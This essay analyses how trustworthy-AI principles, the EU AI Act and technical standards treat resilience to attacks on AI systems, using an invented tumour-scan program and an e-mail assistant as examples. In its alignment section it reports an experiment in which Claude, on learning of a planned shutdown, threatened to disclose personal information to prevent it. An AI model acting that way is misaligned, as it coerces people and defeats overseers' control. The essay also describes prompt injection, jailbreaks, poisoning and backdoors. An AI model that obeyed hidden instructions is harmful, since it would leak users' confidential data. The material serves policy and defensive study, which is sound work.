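# Resilience to adversarial attack in trustworthy AI principles and technical standards

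## Attacks on AI systems, and the steps from a principle to a test

Adversarial resilience is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack, and to limit and recover from the damage when an attack succeeds. Almost every published list of principles for trustworthy AI asks for it in some form, and the European Union has written it into its Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act). There is much less agreement on how much resilience is enough and how to check for it.

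AI systems need the same protections as other software, such as patched servers and guarded passwords. They also face newer attacks that work through the model itself, the part of the system that learned its behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts this field with cryptography. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such a proof for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. As a result, claims of resilience rely heavily on testing.

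### Two example systems

The first of two invented examples is a program that a hospital buys to flag possible tumours on scans. The vendor trained it on scans that doctors had labelled. It gives each new scan a score and marks any scan that scores above a threshold as suspicious for the radiologist. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* mentions two real products of this general kind, Transpara and Mammoscreen, which are breast-screening tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

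The other system is an assistant that reads and answers a firm's e-mail using a large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions. The firm has given the assistant a page of hidden instructions on tone and policy, access to the mail archive and address book, and permission to send replies without anyone's approval.

Judging by the medical literature, an attacker would mostly want money from the tumour program. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, on attacks against eye-imaging software, gives the example of manipulated reports that support insurance fraud or a false claim for reimbursement. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* describes a similar fraud, in which someone alters a lung scan so that a program reads it as COVID-19. The equivalent here is a healthy scan that the program flags. Someone who wished to harm a particular patient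 would want the opposite error, a real tumour that the program misses.

Motives like these are weaker evidence than actual cases. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* also argues from incentives, saying that attackers will probably turn up because healthcare is full of competing interests and machine learning is moving into clinics. Vassilev and colleagues provide firmer evidence from identity checks. They report that ID.me, a face recognition service used by several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 in order to claim unemployment benefits. It seems reasonable to expect similar attempts wherever people must get past a model to receive a payment.

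Someone attacking the e-mail assistant would want to read the firm's confidential mail or send messages in its name. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could make a model inside an e-mail program forward selected messages to an outside inbox, or pass a malicious message on to every contact, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

### The kinds of attack

An evasion attack gives a working model an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to make the model produce a wrong or unwanted output. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, so a medical scan could look the same to a radiologist but get a different result from the program. The change can also be crude. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial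 examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Some definitions of adversarial examples may not cover crude attacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two European standards bodies, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which may well exclude a heavily cropped image. The draft's separate definition of "model evasion" is broad enough to include it. A tester who used only the narrower definition could leave out the attacks that real fraudsters use.

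Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data, or with pre-trained components the developer builds on, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which routine performance checks usually catch. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A hospital that tested a backdoored program on ordinary scans would probably see nothing wrong.

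A confidentiality attack extracts information from the system, such as training data, hidden instructions, or the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Even learning that a person's scan was in the training data could reveal that she had been a cancer patient. Attackers often copy a model so that they can use the copy to prepare stronger attacks on the original.

In a prompt injection attack, instructions given to a language model directly, or hidden in material it reads, turn it from its intended use. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV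 as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model separates commands from data. Programmers fixed a comparable weakness in databases by enforcing that separation, but David C thinks it very possible that language models will never get an equally complete fix.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, whereas in a hidden injection the user is often the victim. Jailbreaks do not apply to the tumour program because it has no requests to refuse. An employee could jailbreak the e-mail assistant, but e-mails from strangers are a greater threat to the firm.

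Documents do not always use the same name for the same attack. If someone plants a false document in the archive that the e-mail assistant consults, CEN-CENELEC would count that as data poisoning, because its definition includes data that a finished system retrieves. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage, and discuss planted documents under indirect prompt injection.

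### Threat models

No system withstands every conceivable attacker, so a claim of resilience means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers assume them to see the worst case. The scheme has no separate category for the attacker's effort, although it can determine the result of a test. Recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, so a tester who stops after 100 may pass a program that a more persistent attacker would fool.

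Suppose a dishonest employee in the hospital's imaging department attacks the tumour program, and a stranger with an e-mail account attacks the assistant.

| | Tumour program | E-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | A healthy scan flagged, to support a false insurance claim | Copies of confidential mail |
| Knows | Which public model the vendor started from, but not the final parameters | How such assistants generally work, but not the firm's hidden instructions |
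| Can touch | Image files after the scanner has made them and before the program reads them | The text of any message sent to the firm |
| Can spend | Some weeks of work and a few hundred trial scans | Thousands of messages, at almost no cost |

Each entry is a choice, and someone could defend a different one. Even knowing the vendor's starting point can help an attacker. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warn that an attacker can build a stand-in from the same public model, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack against the real target. If the employee could contribute scans to the vendor's next training set, the threat would become poisoning, and a test with altered scans would be the wrong test.

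The assistant's job largely determines what an attacker can touch, since anybody may write to the firm. David C passes on a simple design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from searching the archive while it reads a stranger's letter, and such searches are much of what the firm wanted it for.

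### From principle to pass mark

A threat model says whom to defend against. Getting from a general wish for resilience to a verdict on a particular product takes a chain of seven links:

1. A principle names a quality that AI systems ought to have.
2. A requirement obliges somebody to provide it, for a stated class of systems.
3. A technical standard, a document from a standards body, sets out agreed terms, requirements or test methods.
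4. A test method lays down how to attack the system, so that two laboratories would do the same thing.
5. A metric turns the outcome into a number.
6. A pass mark is the value that the system must reach to count as compliant.
7. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the provider or an outside body establishes that the system meets the requirements.

One document can cover several of the steps from a principle to a test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a European standard may prescribe terminology, performance levels and test methods. They also explain that the AI Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on standards for the technical detail, and that providers gain a legal advantage if they follow the standards that the European Commission has accepted.

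Now follow the sentence "the system shall be resilient to attack" down the chain for the tumour program.

The principle of resilience to attack does not specify whether "the system" is the model alone or the model together with the people and safeguards around it. A fooled scan-reading program does limited damage if a radiologist reads every scan regardless, but a great deal if the hospital has come to rely on the program's flags. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act mostly regulates whole systems while machine learning research mostly studies models, so most of the available evidence is about models.

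A legal requirement also specifies who must comply. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, vendors must ensure that high-risk systems, a class that includes AI in medical devices, reach an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It remains unclear what level is appropriate for the tumour program. It is also arguably unclear whether the dishonest employee counts as an unauthorised third party, since the employee is authorised to handle the image files.

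The vendor would turn to the draft standard from CEN-CENELEC. It defines the main attacks, and its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Those criteria could be a number to reach or a list of steps to carry out and document, and the two would place very different obligations on the vendor. The two bodies circulated the draft for comment in May 2026 and may still change it.

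The tester then has to decide which attacks to run and how hard to try. A fixed list of known attacks is easy to run and repeatable, but a defence can pass it and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who got around 13 published defences in this way. The tester also has to decide how far the attacker may alter a scan. The test might allow only faint noise, or it might also allow a painted-in tumour that would fool the radiologist as well. Without agreement on such points, two laboratories can test the same program and reach opposite conclusions, and Vassilev and colleagues say that results in the field are routinely incomparable.

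If the laboratories do agree on a method, the obvious metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. But different results harm different parties. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* names patients, healthcare providers and insurers as those a false diagnosis would harm. An attack that hides a tumour harms the patient, while one that produces a false positive for a fraudulent claim chiefly harms the insurer. A single rate averaged over both could look acceptable even if the program is easy to fool in the more dangerous direction.

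If the attack succeeds on 8 scans in 100, neither Vassilev and colleagues nor the NCSC provides a threshold for judging whether that is good enough. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application, and the NCSC did not write its principles for grading systems. Setting a threshold also involves a trade-off. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples, is among the more dependable defences against evasion, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A stricter threshold could therefore mean more missed tumours among patients whom nobody is attacking. Deciding how many missed tumours to accept to make fraud harder is partly a medical and moral question, which a testing laboratory has no special authority to answer.

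Conformity assessment requires deciding who checks the system and when. The vendor knows the system best but has the most to gain from a pass, while an outside body has less at stake but may have less access to the model. Either party's results become outdated as vendors retrain their models and attackers develop new techniques, which is why the NCSC holds that nobody will ever be able to assure complete security. A certificate covers, at best, the version tested and the attacks the testers knew at the time.

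The most obvious gap is the lack of a pass mark, but one would be of little use if laboratories cannot reproduce one another's attacks, or if the law has not settled which attackers must be considered.

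## What trustworthy AI principles say about attack

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public-private initiatives had published principles or values for AI by 2019. Six texts matter most for resilience to attack, because of the bodies behind them or the rules later based on them. They come from the OECD, an expert group that the European Commission set up, NIST, the G7 group of large industrial democracies, UNESCO, and China's national cybersecurity standards committee.

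To test a system against one of these texts, a tester would need to learn from the text who the attacker is, which attacks count, how much resistance is enough, and who checks the system.

### Six texts, four questions

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". It doesn't mention attackers, so an attack has to count either as misuse or as an adverse condition. The OECD's page explaining the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, includes "digital security risks" among adverse conditions.

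The word "unreasonable" is the OECD's only hint of how much resistance it expects. On the explanatory page, the OECD suggests that consumer protection law already identifies unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. This gives the vendor of the tumour program little guidance, because the legislators who wrote consumer law probably weren't thinking of altered scans.

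The OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024, and two of the changes bear on attack. Under Principle 1.4, there should now be ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves badly. This fits the part of adversarial resilience concerned with limiting damage, since a firm needs to be able to switch off an e-mail assistant that has begun forwarding confidential mail. Under Principle 1.2, there should now be safeguards against "intentional misuse". That would cover an employee who jailbreaks the assistant, but it less clearly covers a stranger who hides an instruction in an e-mail, because the stranger is not really a user of the system. The OECD's summary of the 2024 changes mentions generative AI several times but has no entry on attacks against AI systems. The 2026 edition of the text records no later revision.

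The OECD calls on "AI actors", meaning those who develop, deploy or operate a system, to manage the risks themselves. It also asks governments to promote global technical standards. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to follow it.

The European text went into more detail. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission created in 2018, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. Resilience to attack falls under the second of the guidelines' seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety". In its final list of questions for developers, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group asks that systems behave as intended even when "other agents (human or artificial)" interact with them adversarially. An attacker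 could therefore be another AI system, such as a different firm's assistant sending messages to the system under attack.

The 2020 list names data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion, and defines the last as inferring the model's parameters. Researchers usually call that model extraction, and use "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct training data. A vendor who relied on the list's definition might check whether a competitor could copy the tumour program, but not whether patients' scans could leak out of it.

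NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations published in January 2023, lists "secure and resilient" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It describes a resilient system as one that withstands unexpected adverse events or, if it cannot, degrades safely. The framework mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. Organisations are expected to evaluate and document security and resilience themselves.

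NIST acknowledges on its topic page *AI Research*, updated in August 2026, that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address evasion, model extraction, membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and other attacks on machine learning. It is now writing sets of security controls for particular uses, including predictive models, language-model assistants and AI agents. These would cover both the tumour program and the e-mail assistant.

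The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is a voluntary code for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The attack it covers most clearly is theft, including theft by insiders. Under the code, developers should protect model weights (the learned parameters), algorithms, servers and datasets, and should test their systems with a mix of internal and independent external methods. The code would apply to the company that built the language model inside the e-mail assistant, but probably not to the firm that gave the assistant access to its archive. The maker of a tumour program would normally fall outside its scope.

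UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has the most demanding wording. It states that "vulnerabilities to attack" should be "prevented and eliminated" throughout a system's life. No system in use could meet that literally, so it is presumably an aspiration, in which case the Recommendation does not specify how resilient a system must be.

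China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most recently revised of the six. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, led work on the first version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this version treated vulnerability to adversarial attacks as a risk inherent in the technology, and describes it as a governance "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

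Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that it lists adversarial attacks among technical risks, poisoning and privacy leakage among data risks, and malicious exploitation among application risks, with technical measures for each category. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, adds that the recommendations cover each stage of a system's life cycle. Much of the new concern, however, is with other risks, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, emphasise the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They also call the body that issued the framework China's most influential AI standards body. Because the same body issues principles and writes standards,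 the route from one to the other may be shorter in China than in Europe, where separate bodies handled the two.

| Text | Attacker | Named attacks | Resistance required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Not mentioned, though "misuse" is | None | No "unreasonable" risk | Those who develop or run the system |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, guidelines (2019) and final list (2020) | Adversarial agents, human or artificial | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion | No level given | The organisation itself |
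| NIST framework (2023) | Not described | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, theft of models or data | Withstand adverse events or degrade safely | The organisation itself |
| G7 code (2023) | Thieves, including insiders, and misusers | Theft of model weights | Security appropriate to the risks | The developer, with some outside testing |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Not mentioned | None | Vulnerabilities "eliminated" | States, through impact assessments |
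| China's framework (version 2.0, 2025) | Malicious users, without detail | Adversarial attacks, data poisoning, privacy leakage | Measures for each category of risk | Left to more detailed rules |

Whether a text names attacks seems to depend on who wrote it. The expert group, NIST and TC260 are technical bodies, and all three list attacks known in machine learning research. The OECD and UNESCO texts, which governments negotiated, list none. The technical bodies were no more precise than the governments about how much resistance is enough.

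### From a principle to a ticked box

The European guidelines of 2019 included a pilot version of the assessment list, which turns the requirement that a system resist attack into questions about what its maker has done. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces these questions, the first of which begins "Did you assess potential forms of attacks".

The vendor of the tumour program could truthfully answer yes after an engineer and a product manager met for an afternoon, wrote down evasion, poisoning and model theft, and filed the note. The answer would be the same whether an attacker could fool the program with 8 of every 100 altered scans or with 80.

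The other questions on attack are not much harder to satisfy. One is whether the developer considered different types of vulnerability, and the same note would satisfy it. Another is whether the developer put measures in place to ensure resilience. If the vendor smooths every incoming scan to remove faint noise, the answer is yes, even if an adaptive attack would get past the smoothing. The closest to a test is whether the developer verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations, since somebody has to run the system to find out. But the developer can answer yes to this too, however badly the system behaved.

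The *Checklist* from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of data use, goes a step further by turning the questions into statements with a box to tick beside each. One statement is "The controller assessed potential forms of attacks", where "controller" is the data protection term for the organisation that decides how personal data are used. A ticked box shows only that someone considered possible attacks, not how the system behaves under attack, which was the subject of the original principle.

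The expert group improved the questions after testing a pilot list in the second half of 2019 through fifty in-depth company interviews and two public questionnaires. The pilot list mentioned "data pollution, physical infrastructure, cyber-attacks". The final list of July 2020 replaced these with the more specific attacks in the table. It also added a question about cybersecurity certification and the question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?". Red-teaming means having people play the attacker, and a pentest, or penetration test, is an authorised attempt to break in.

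Asking vendors whether a system has been red-teamed is an advance, because they can honestly answer yes only if testers have attacked it. But the answer doesn't include the results, so a vendor whose testers fooled the system within an hour can give the same answer as one whose testers tried for a month and failed.

The only question under "Resilience to Attack and Security" that needs a numerical answer is how long the provider will supply security updates. The group was more specific about accuracy. In a footnote a page later, it suggests monitoring false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, a standard measure that combines both kinds of error. It suggests no comparable measures for resilience. Under general safety, it asks whether developers defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use. A conscientious vendor could respond by setting a maximum attack success rate,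 but the vendor would be choosing both the measure and the limit.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI never offered these lists as tests, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed ones. The pilot version stated that completing it was not evidence of legal compliance and that developers would need to adapt it to their own system. The group described the final version as a self-assessment tool meant to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and its members did not guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements. A small vendor that had never heard of poisoning would learn from the list that it is a risk.

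The answers can mislead other people who rely on them. The European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* calls the final list a "checklist", and a hospital choosing between two tumour programs could easily take a completed checklist as evidence that one of them resists attack.

### How attack moved from robustness to cybersecurity

The guidelines also shaped the law, and Nolte and colleagues have traced how the wording changed. The 2019 guidelines placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", a principle that did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper, which elaborated on the guidelines, still listed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It put resilience to attack under cybersecurity,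 where it stayed in the final Act.

The change may have been more gradual than these three documents suggest, because the expert group was already treating attack partly as a cybersecurity matter. Its final list, which appeared between the White Paper and the draft law, kept attack under technical robustness. But the list also included a question about whether the system had a cybersecurity certificate, such as one under the scheme in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019.

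One plausible reason for the move is that cybersecurity was the better established term. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act had already defined it, whereas robustness was new to EU legislation and the AI Act never defines it. Cybersecurity would therefore have been the natural choice for drafters who wanted to tie duties about attackers to existing law.

The older arrangement remains only in Recital 27 of the final Act, which refers back to the 2019 guidelines and describes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of the drafting process. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and are not strictly binding, so a court would presumably give more weight to the articles.

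The recital can still mislead engineers. Machine learning researchers call their work on adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", so an engineer who read the recital would conclude that the Act uses "robustness" in the same way. However, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity, and the CEN-CENELEC draft that defines the attacks is a cybersecurity standard. An engineer who looked only in the robustness standard might find few rules on adversarial examples.

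### Can principles work without enforcement?

Mittelstadt argues that principles alone will not deliver what they promise. He observes that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have strongly influenced how doctors behave. He attributes that influence to four supports that medicine had and AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share the aim of getting the patient well, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI companies, by contrast, owe their main duty to shareholders. For resilience, this means that the vendor of the tumour program pays for any extra protection, while patients and insurers bear most of the losses from an attack.

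In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission considered whether vendors would make good products anyway to keep their customers. Nolte and colleagues report that, for accuracy and robustness, it accepted that a provider would have to make sure its product worked, but wanted legal requirements so that substandard providers would have to improve. The need to keep customers seems even less likely to make vendors protect their products against deliberate attack. A hospital will probably notice if a program misses tumours in everyday use, but it has no easy way to notice weakness against an attack that nobody has yet tried.

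Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association issued its first code in 1847 and has revised it many times, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed atrocities in human experimentation. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable record of what good conduct requires. According to Mittelstadt, their statements of principle therefore rely on words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can sincerely interpret in conflicting ways.

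This part of the argument applies less neatly to resilience. People disagree deeply about what fairness is, but nobody seriously thinks a tumour-detection program should be easy to fool. They are more likely to disagree about how many more tumours the program can miss in exchange for being harder to fool. An insurer worried about fraud might accept more missed tumours, but a patient might not.

Third, AI development lacks a proven way to turn principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and detailed institutional policies for this purpose. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can simply deduce a specific requirement from a general principle, because each step involves new choices about the technology and its use. Each requirement therefore needs its own justification, even if the principle behind it is widely accepted.

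Finally, AI development has few ways to hold people to account. Unlike doctors, software engineers usually need no licence that they could lose for negligence, and their main professional associations can do little more than expel them. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of conduct has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

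That is the best evidence in the paper, though it concerns professional ethics in general. Engineers may respond differently to a security requirement, which looks more like ordinary technical work. The evidence fits the history of the assessment list, since Mittelstadt warns that people often treat codes as checklists and follow the letter rather than the spirit. He concludes that principles without sanctions may provide only "false assurances", because a company can sign up without giving anything up and gain a reputation for trustworthiness.

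Defenders of principles can reply that vague wording made agreement possible, and that agreement made later law possible. The OECD (2024) counts 47 adherents to its principles, including the EU, and says their general scope makes them applicable to AI developments around the world. If the OECD had proposed a maximum attack success rate in 2019, it would probably have won little support, and the figure might have been obsolete within a few years. For example, a test written in 2019 would probably not have included instructions hidden in e-mails that a language model reads.

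There is also some evidence that the principles had effects. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) compares how AI rules around the world put Principle 1.4 into practice, which suggests that the principle is at least a common point of reference for those rules.

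The first of these facts is weaker support than it looks, because the definition of an AI system is one of the more exact passages in the Recommendation, and the OECD revised it in 2023 to keep it technically accurate. Its spread shows that governments are willing to adopt precise wording. Diplomacy also cannot fully explain why the principles do not set a level of resistance to attack, because the expert group and NIST had no signatories to win over and still did not set one. A more likely reason is that the right level depends on the application, which is also why Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend one.

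The European history is better evidence for the reply. Nolte and colleagues regard the 2019 guidelines as the conceptual basis of the AI Act, and the first draft of the law followed only two years later. Nobody can know whether the EU would have legislated without the guidelines, but the connection between the two is clear. Mittelstadt conceded that a principled approach "could be deemed successful" if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects. The Act partly meets that condition. Its binding requirements for high-risk systems largely answer his complaint about missing legal accountability in that area, but it works as product safety law and does not oblige vendors to put patients first.

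The reply therefore explains how binding rules came about. It is a weaker answer to Mittelstadt's point about translation, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and leaves the detail to standards. If he is right that each step needs its own justification, the support of 47 adherents for the OECD principles does not justify any particular pass mark for the tumour program.

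## Robustness, security and alignment as three different demands

The tumour program could miss tumours for three different reasons. The hospital might buy a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from the training data. Someone might alter a scan so that the program misreads it. Or the vendor might have trained the program to agree with old radiology reports, so it would miss the kinds of tumours those radiologists tended to overlook.

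A program meant to find tumours in medical scans shows how the three demands differ. Robustness is stable performance when inputs or surroundings change by accident, as when a hospital starts using a new scanner. Security is the ability to keep working and protect secrets when an opponent is trying to prevent this and will switch methods if one fails, as when someone deliberately alters a scan. Adversarial resilience is security applied to AI systems. Alignment is whether a system pursues what its makers and users intend. A program trained on old radiology reports is misaligned if it learns to imitate the doctors who wrote them instead of finding tumours.

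In Nolte and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, robustness deals with unintentional causes and cybersecurity with intentional ones. They call the split artificial because the EU's own Cybersecurity Act puts both kinds of cause under cybersecurity. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2022) takes its definitions from safety engineering. It defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, and cybersecurity as freedom from adversarial failures. On these definitions, an attack can succeed without causing a safety failure, for example if it makes a diagnostic program miss a tumour but a radiologist notices it.

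*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who calls a system robust should specify what is supposed to stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For example, the tumour program might keep its overall accuracy on a new scanner but miss more of the small tumours, or it might cope with a new scanner but not with a lower radiation dose. For deliberate attacks, a threat model specifies the changes. The paper also reports that an existing standard on neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". That definition would cover both accidents and attacks, but no system could meet it.

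Alignment can fail even when the inputs are sound and no attacker is present. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's e-mails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the e-mails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. It had understood its goal, but the failure was in the means it used. A test with noisy or maliciously altered inputs would probably not have revealed this failure.

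Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not explicitly require an agent to behave as people expect. Its requirements for high-risk systems use accuracy, consistency and robustness as proxies for this. These proxies work well for an image classifier, because testers can compare its answers with correct ones. They work less well for an agent with an open-ended task, which might satisfy all three and still pursue its goal in ways nobody wanted.

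### Snow, stickers and the worst case

A car's camera might misread one speed-limit sign because snow covers part of it, and another because someone has put a sticker on it. The two images could look nearly the same. But the snow lands there by chance, while a person designing a sticker can test different versions on a copy of the software until one works.

Average performance is weak evidence of performance under attack. Suppose a sticker can be placed on a sign in 10,000 ways, and a camera misreads the sign in 5 of them. If stickers were placed at random, the camera would err once in 2,000 times on average, and a tester who tried 200 random placements would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. An attacker who worked through the placements beforehand would find one of the five and succeed every time.

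Now suppose the manufacturer improves the camera so that only one arrangement fools it. The accident rate falls by four-fifths. An attacker who keeps trying still always succeeds, but needs about 5,000 trials on average to find it, up from about 1,700. The improvement is worth having if attackers give up before then. A tester who checks only whether a fooling sticker exists would miss the improvement, while looking only at the accident rate would exaggerate it.

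Attackers can also repeat a failure that would usually be isolated if it happened by accident. Snow covers different parts of different signs, so most cars read most signs correctly. An attacker who finds a sticker that makes cars misread a sign can put it on every sign in town.

A model can perform better on average than another and yet be more vulnerable to attack. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common technique for training neural networks, improved accuracy but made some models more vulnerable. A developer who compared two versions only on ordinary data could therefore choose the one that is easier to fool.

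The sign becomes a harder case if a teenager puts a band's sticker on it and the camera misreads the sign. The teenager didn't mean to fool a car, so under the AI Act's division this would be a matter of robustness. If a saboteur put the same sticker in the same place, it would be a matter of cybersecurity. The software needs the same repair either way, and the manufacturer may never learn which happened.

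The distinction is still useful, mainly for deciding how to test. A tester can prepare for snow and stray stickers by counting the camera's errors on a representative sample of dirty signs, but preparing for saboteurs requires searching for the signs that the camera gets wrong. How much searching is worthwhile depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues write that protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread.

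### Withstanding an attack and recovering from one

Some definitions of resilience cover only whether an attack succeeds, and others include what happens afterwards. According to Ludvigsen and colleagues, a basic assumption of cybersecurity is that no defence will ever be perfect, which makes the aftermath hard to leave out. They compare a court that relies fully or mostly on automated legal systems with one that does not. An attacker could halt or take over the automated court, unless it had backups that let it return to working without the software. With these backups, a successful attack would do much less damage, though it would be no less likely.

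| Text | Cause of the trouble | Withstanding it | Limiting damage or recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network standard, as reported by Tamponi and colleagues | Any circumstances | Yes | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, robustness | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Yes | Yes, through backup plans |
| AI Act, cybersecurity | Attempts by unauthorised third parties | Yes | Yes, through measures to detect, respond to and control attacks |
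| High-Level Expert Group on AI, guidelines (2019) | Accidents and attacks | Yes | Yes, through fallback plans |
| NIST framework (2023) | Unexpected adverse events | Yes | Yes, by degrading safely |
| OECD Recommendation (revised 2024) | Misuse and adverse conditions | Yes | Yes, through override, repair or decommissioning |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Attack | Yes, by eliminating vulnerabilities | Not in that passage |

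Adversarial resilience includes both resisting attacks and limiting the damage from those that succeed, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 malicious messages to each of two email assistants. The first forwards a confidential document in response to 2% of the messages, and nobody notices, so the firm loses 20 documents. The second would do so for 8% of them, but an alarm shuts it down after the first leak, so the firm loses one. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would choose the first assistant, even though it leaked more documents.

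How much recovery can achieve, though, depends on the kind of harm. The firm can switch the assistant off and repair it, but it cannot make a stranger forget a document they have read. A hospital that keeps copies of the original scans could reread them after discovering an attack, perhaps in time to help the patients. The case for spending money on withstanding attacks is stronger where the damage is permanent.

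### The job applicant and the paying user

In the NCSC's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. She sends the CV at the recruiter's invitation and does not break into anything. Applicants have always tried to present themselves favourably, and some of what they write is intended for software. An applicant might add a long list of skills in white text to get past a program that counts keywords.

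The applicant's instruction is nonetheless an attack as defined here. The recruiter intends the model to judge the applicant's suitability, but the hidden text gets it to approve her regardless. A visible sentence claiming she is perfect for the job might also influence the model, but it would still be a claim for the model to assess. The boundary between a persuasive claim and an instruction is blurred.

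Nolte and colleagues propose a test that helps to separate the two kinds of hidden text. They suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if replacing the AI model with a non-AI model, such as a set of human-written rules, would remove it. The list of white keywords would also fool a simple keyword counter, so that weakness is not specific to AI. The vulnerability to a hidden instruction to approve the candidate is specific to AI, because a keyword counter would ignore the instruction.

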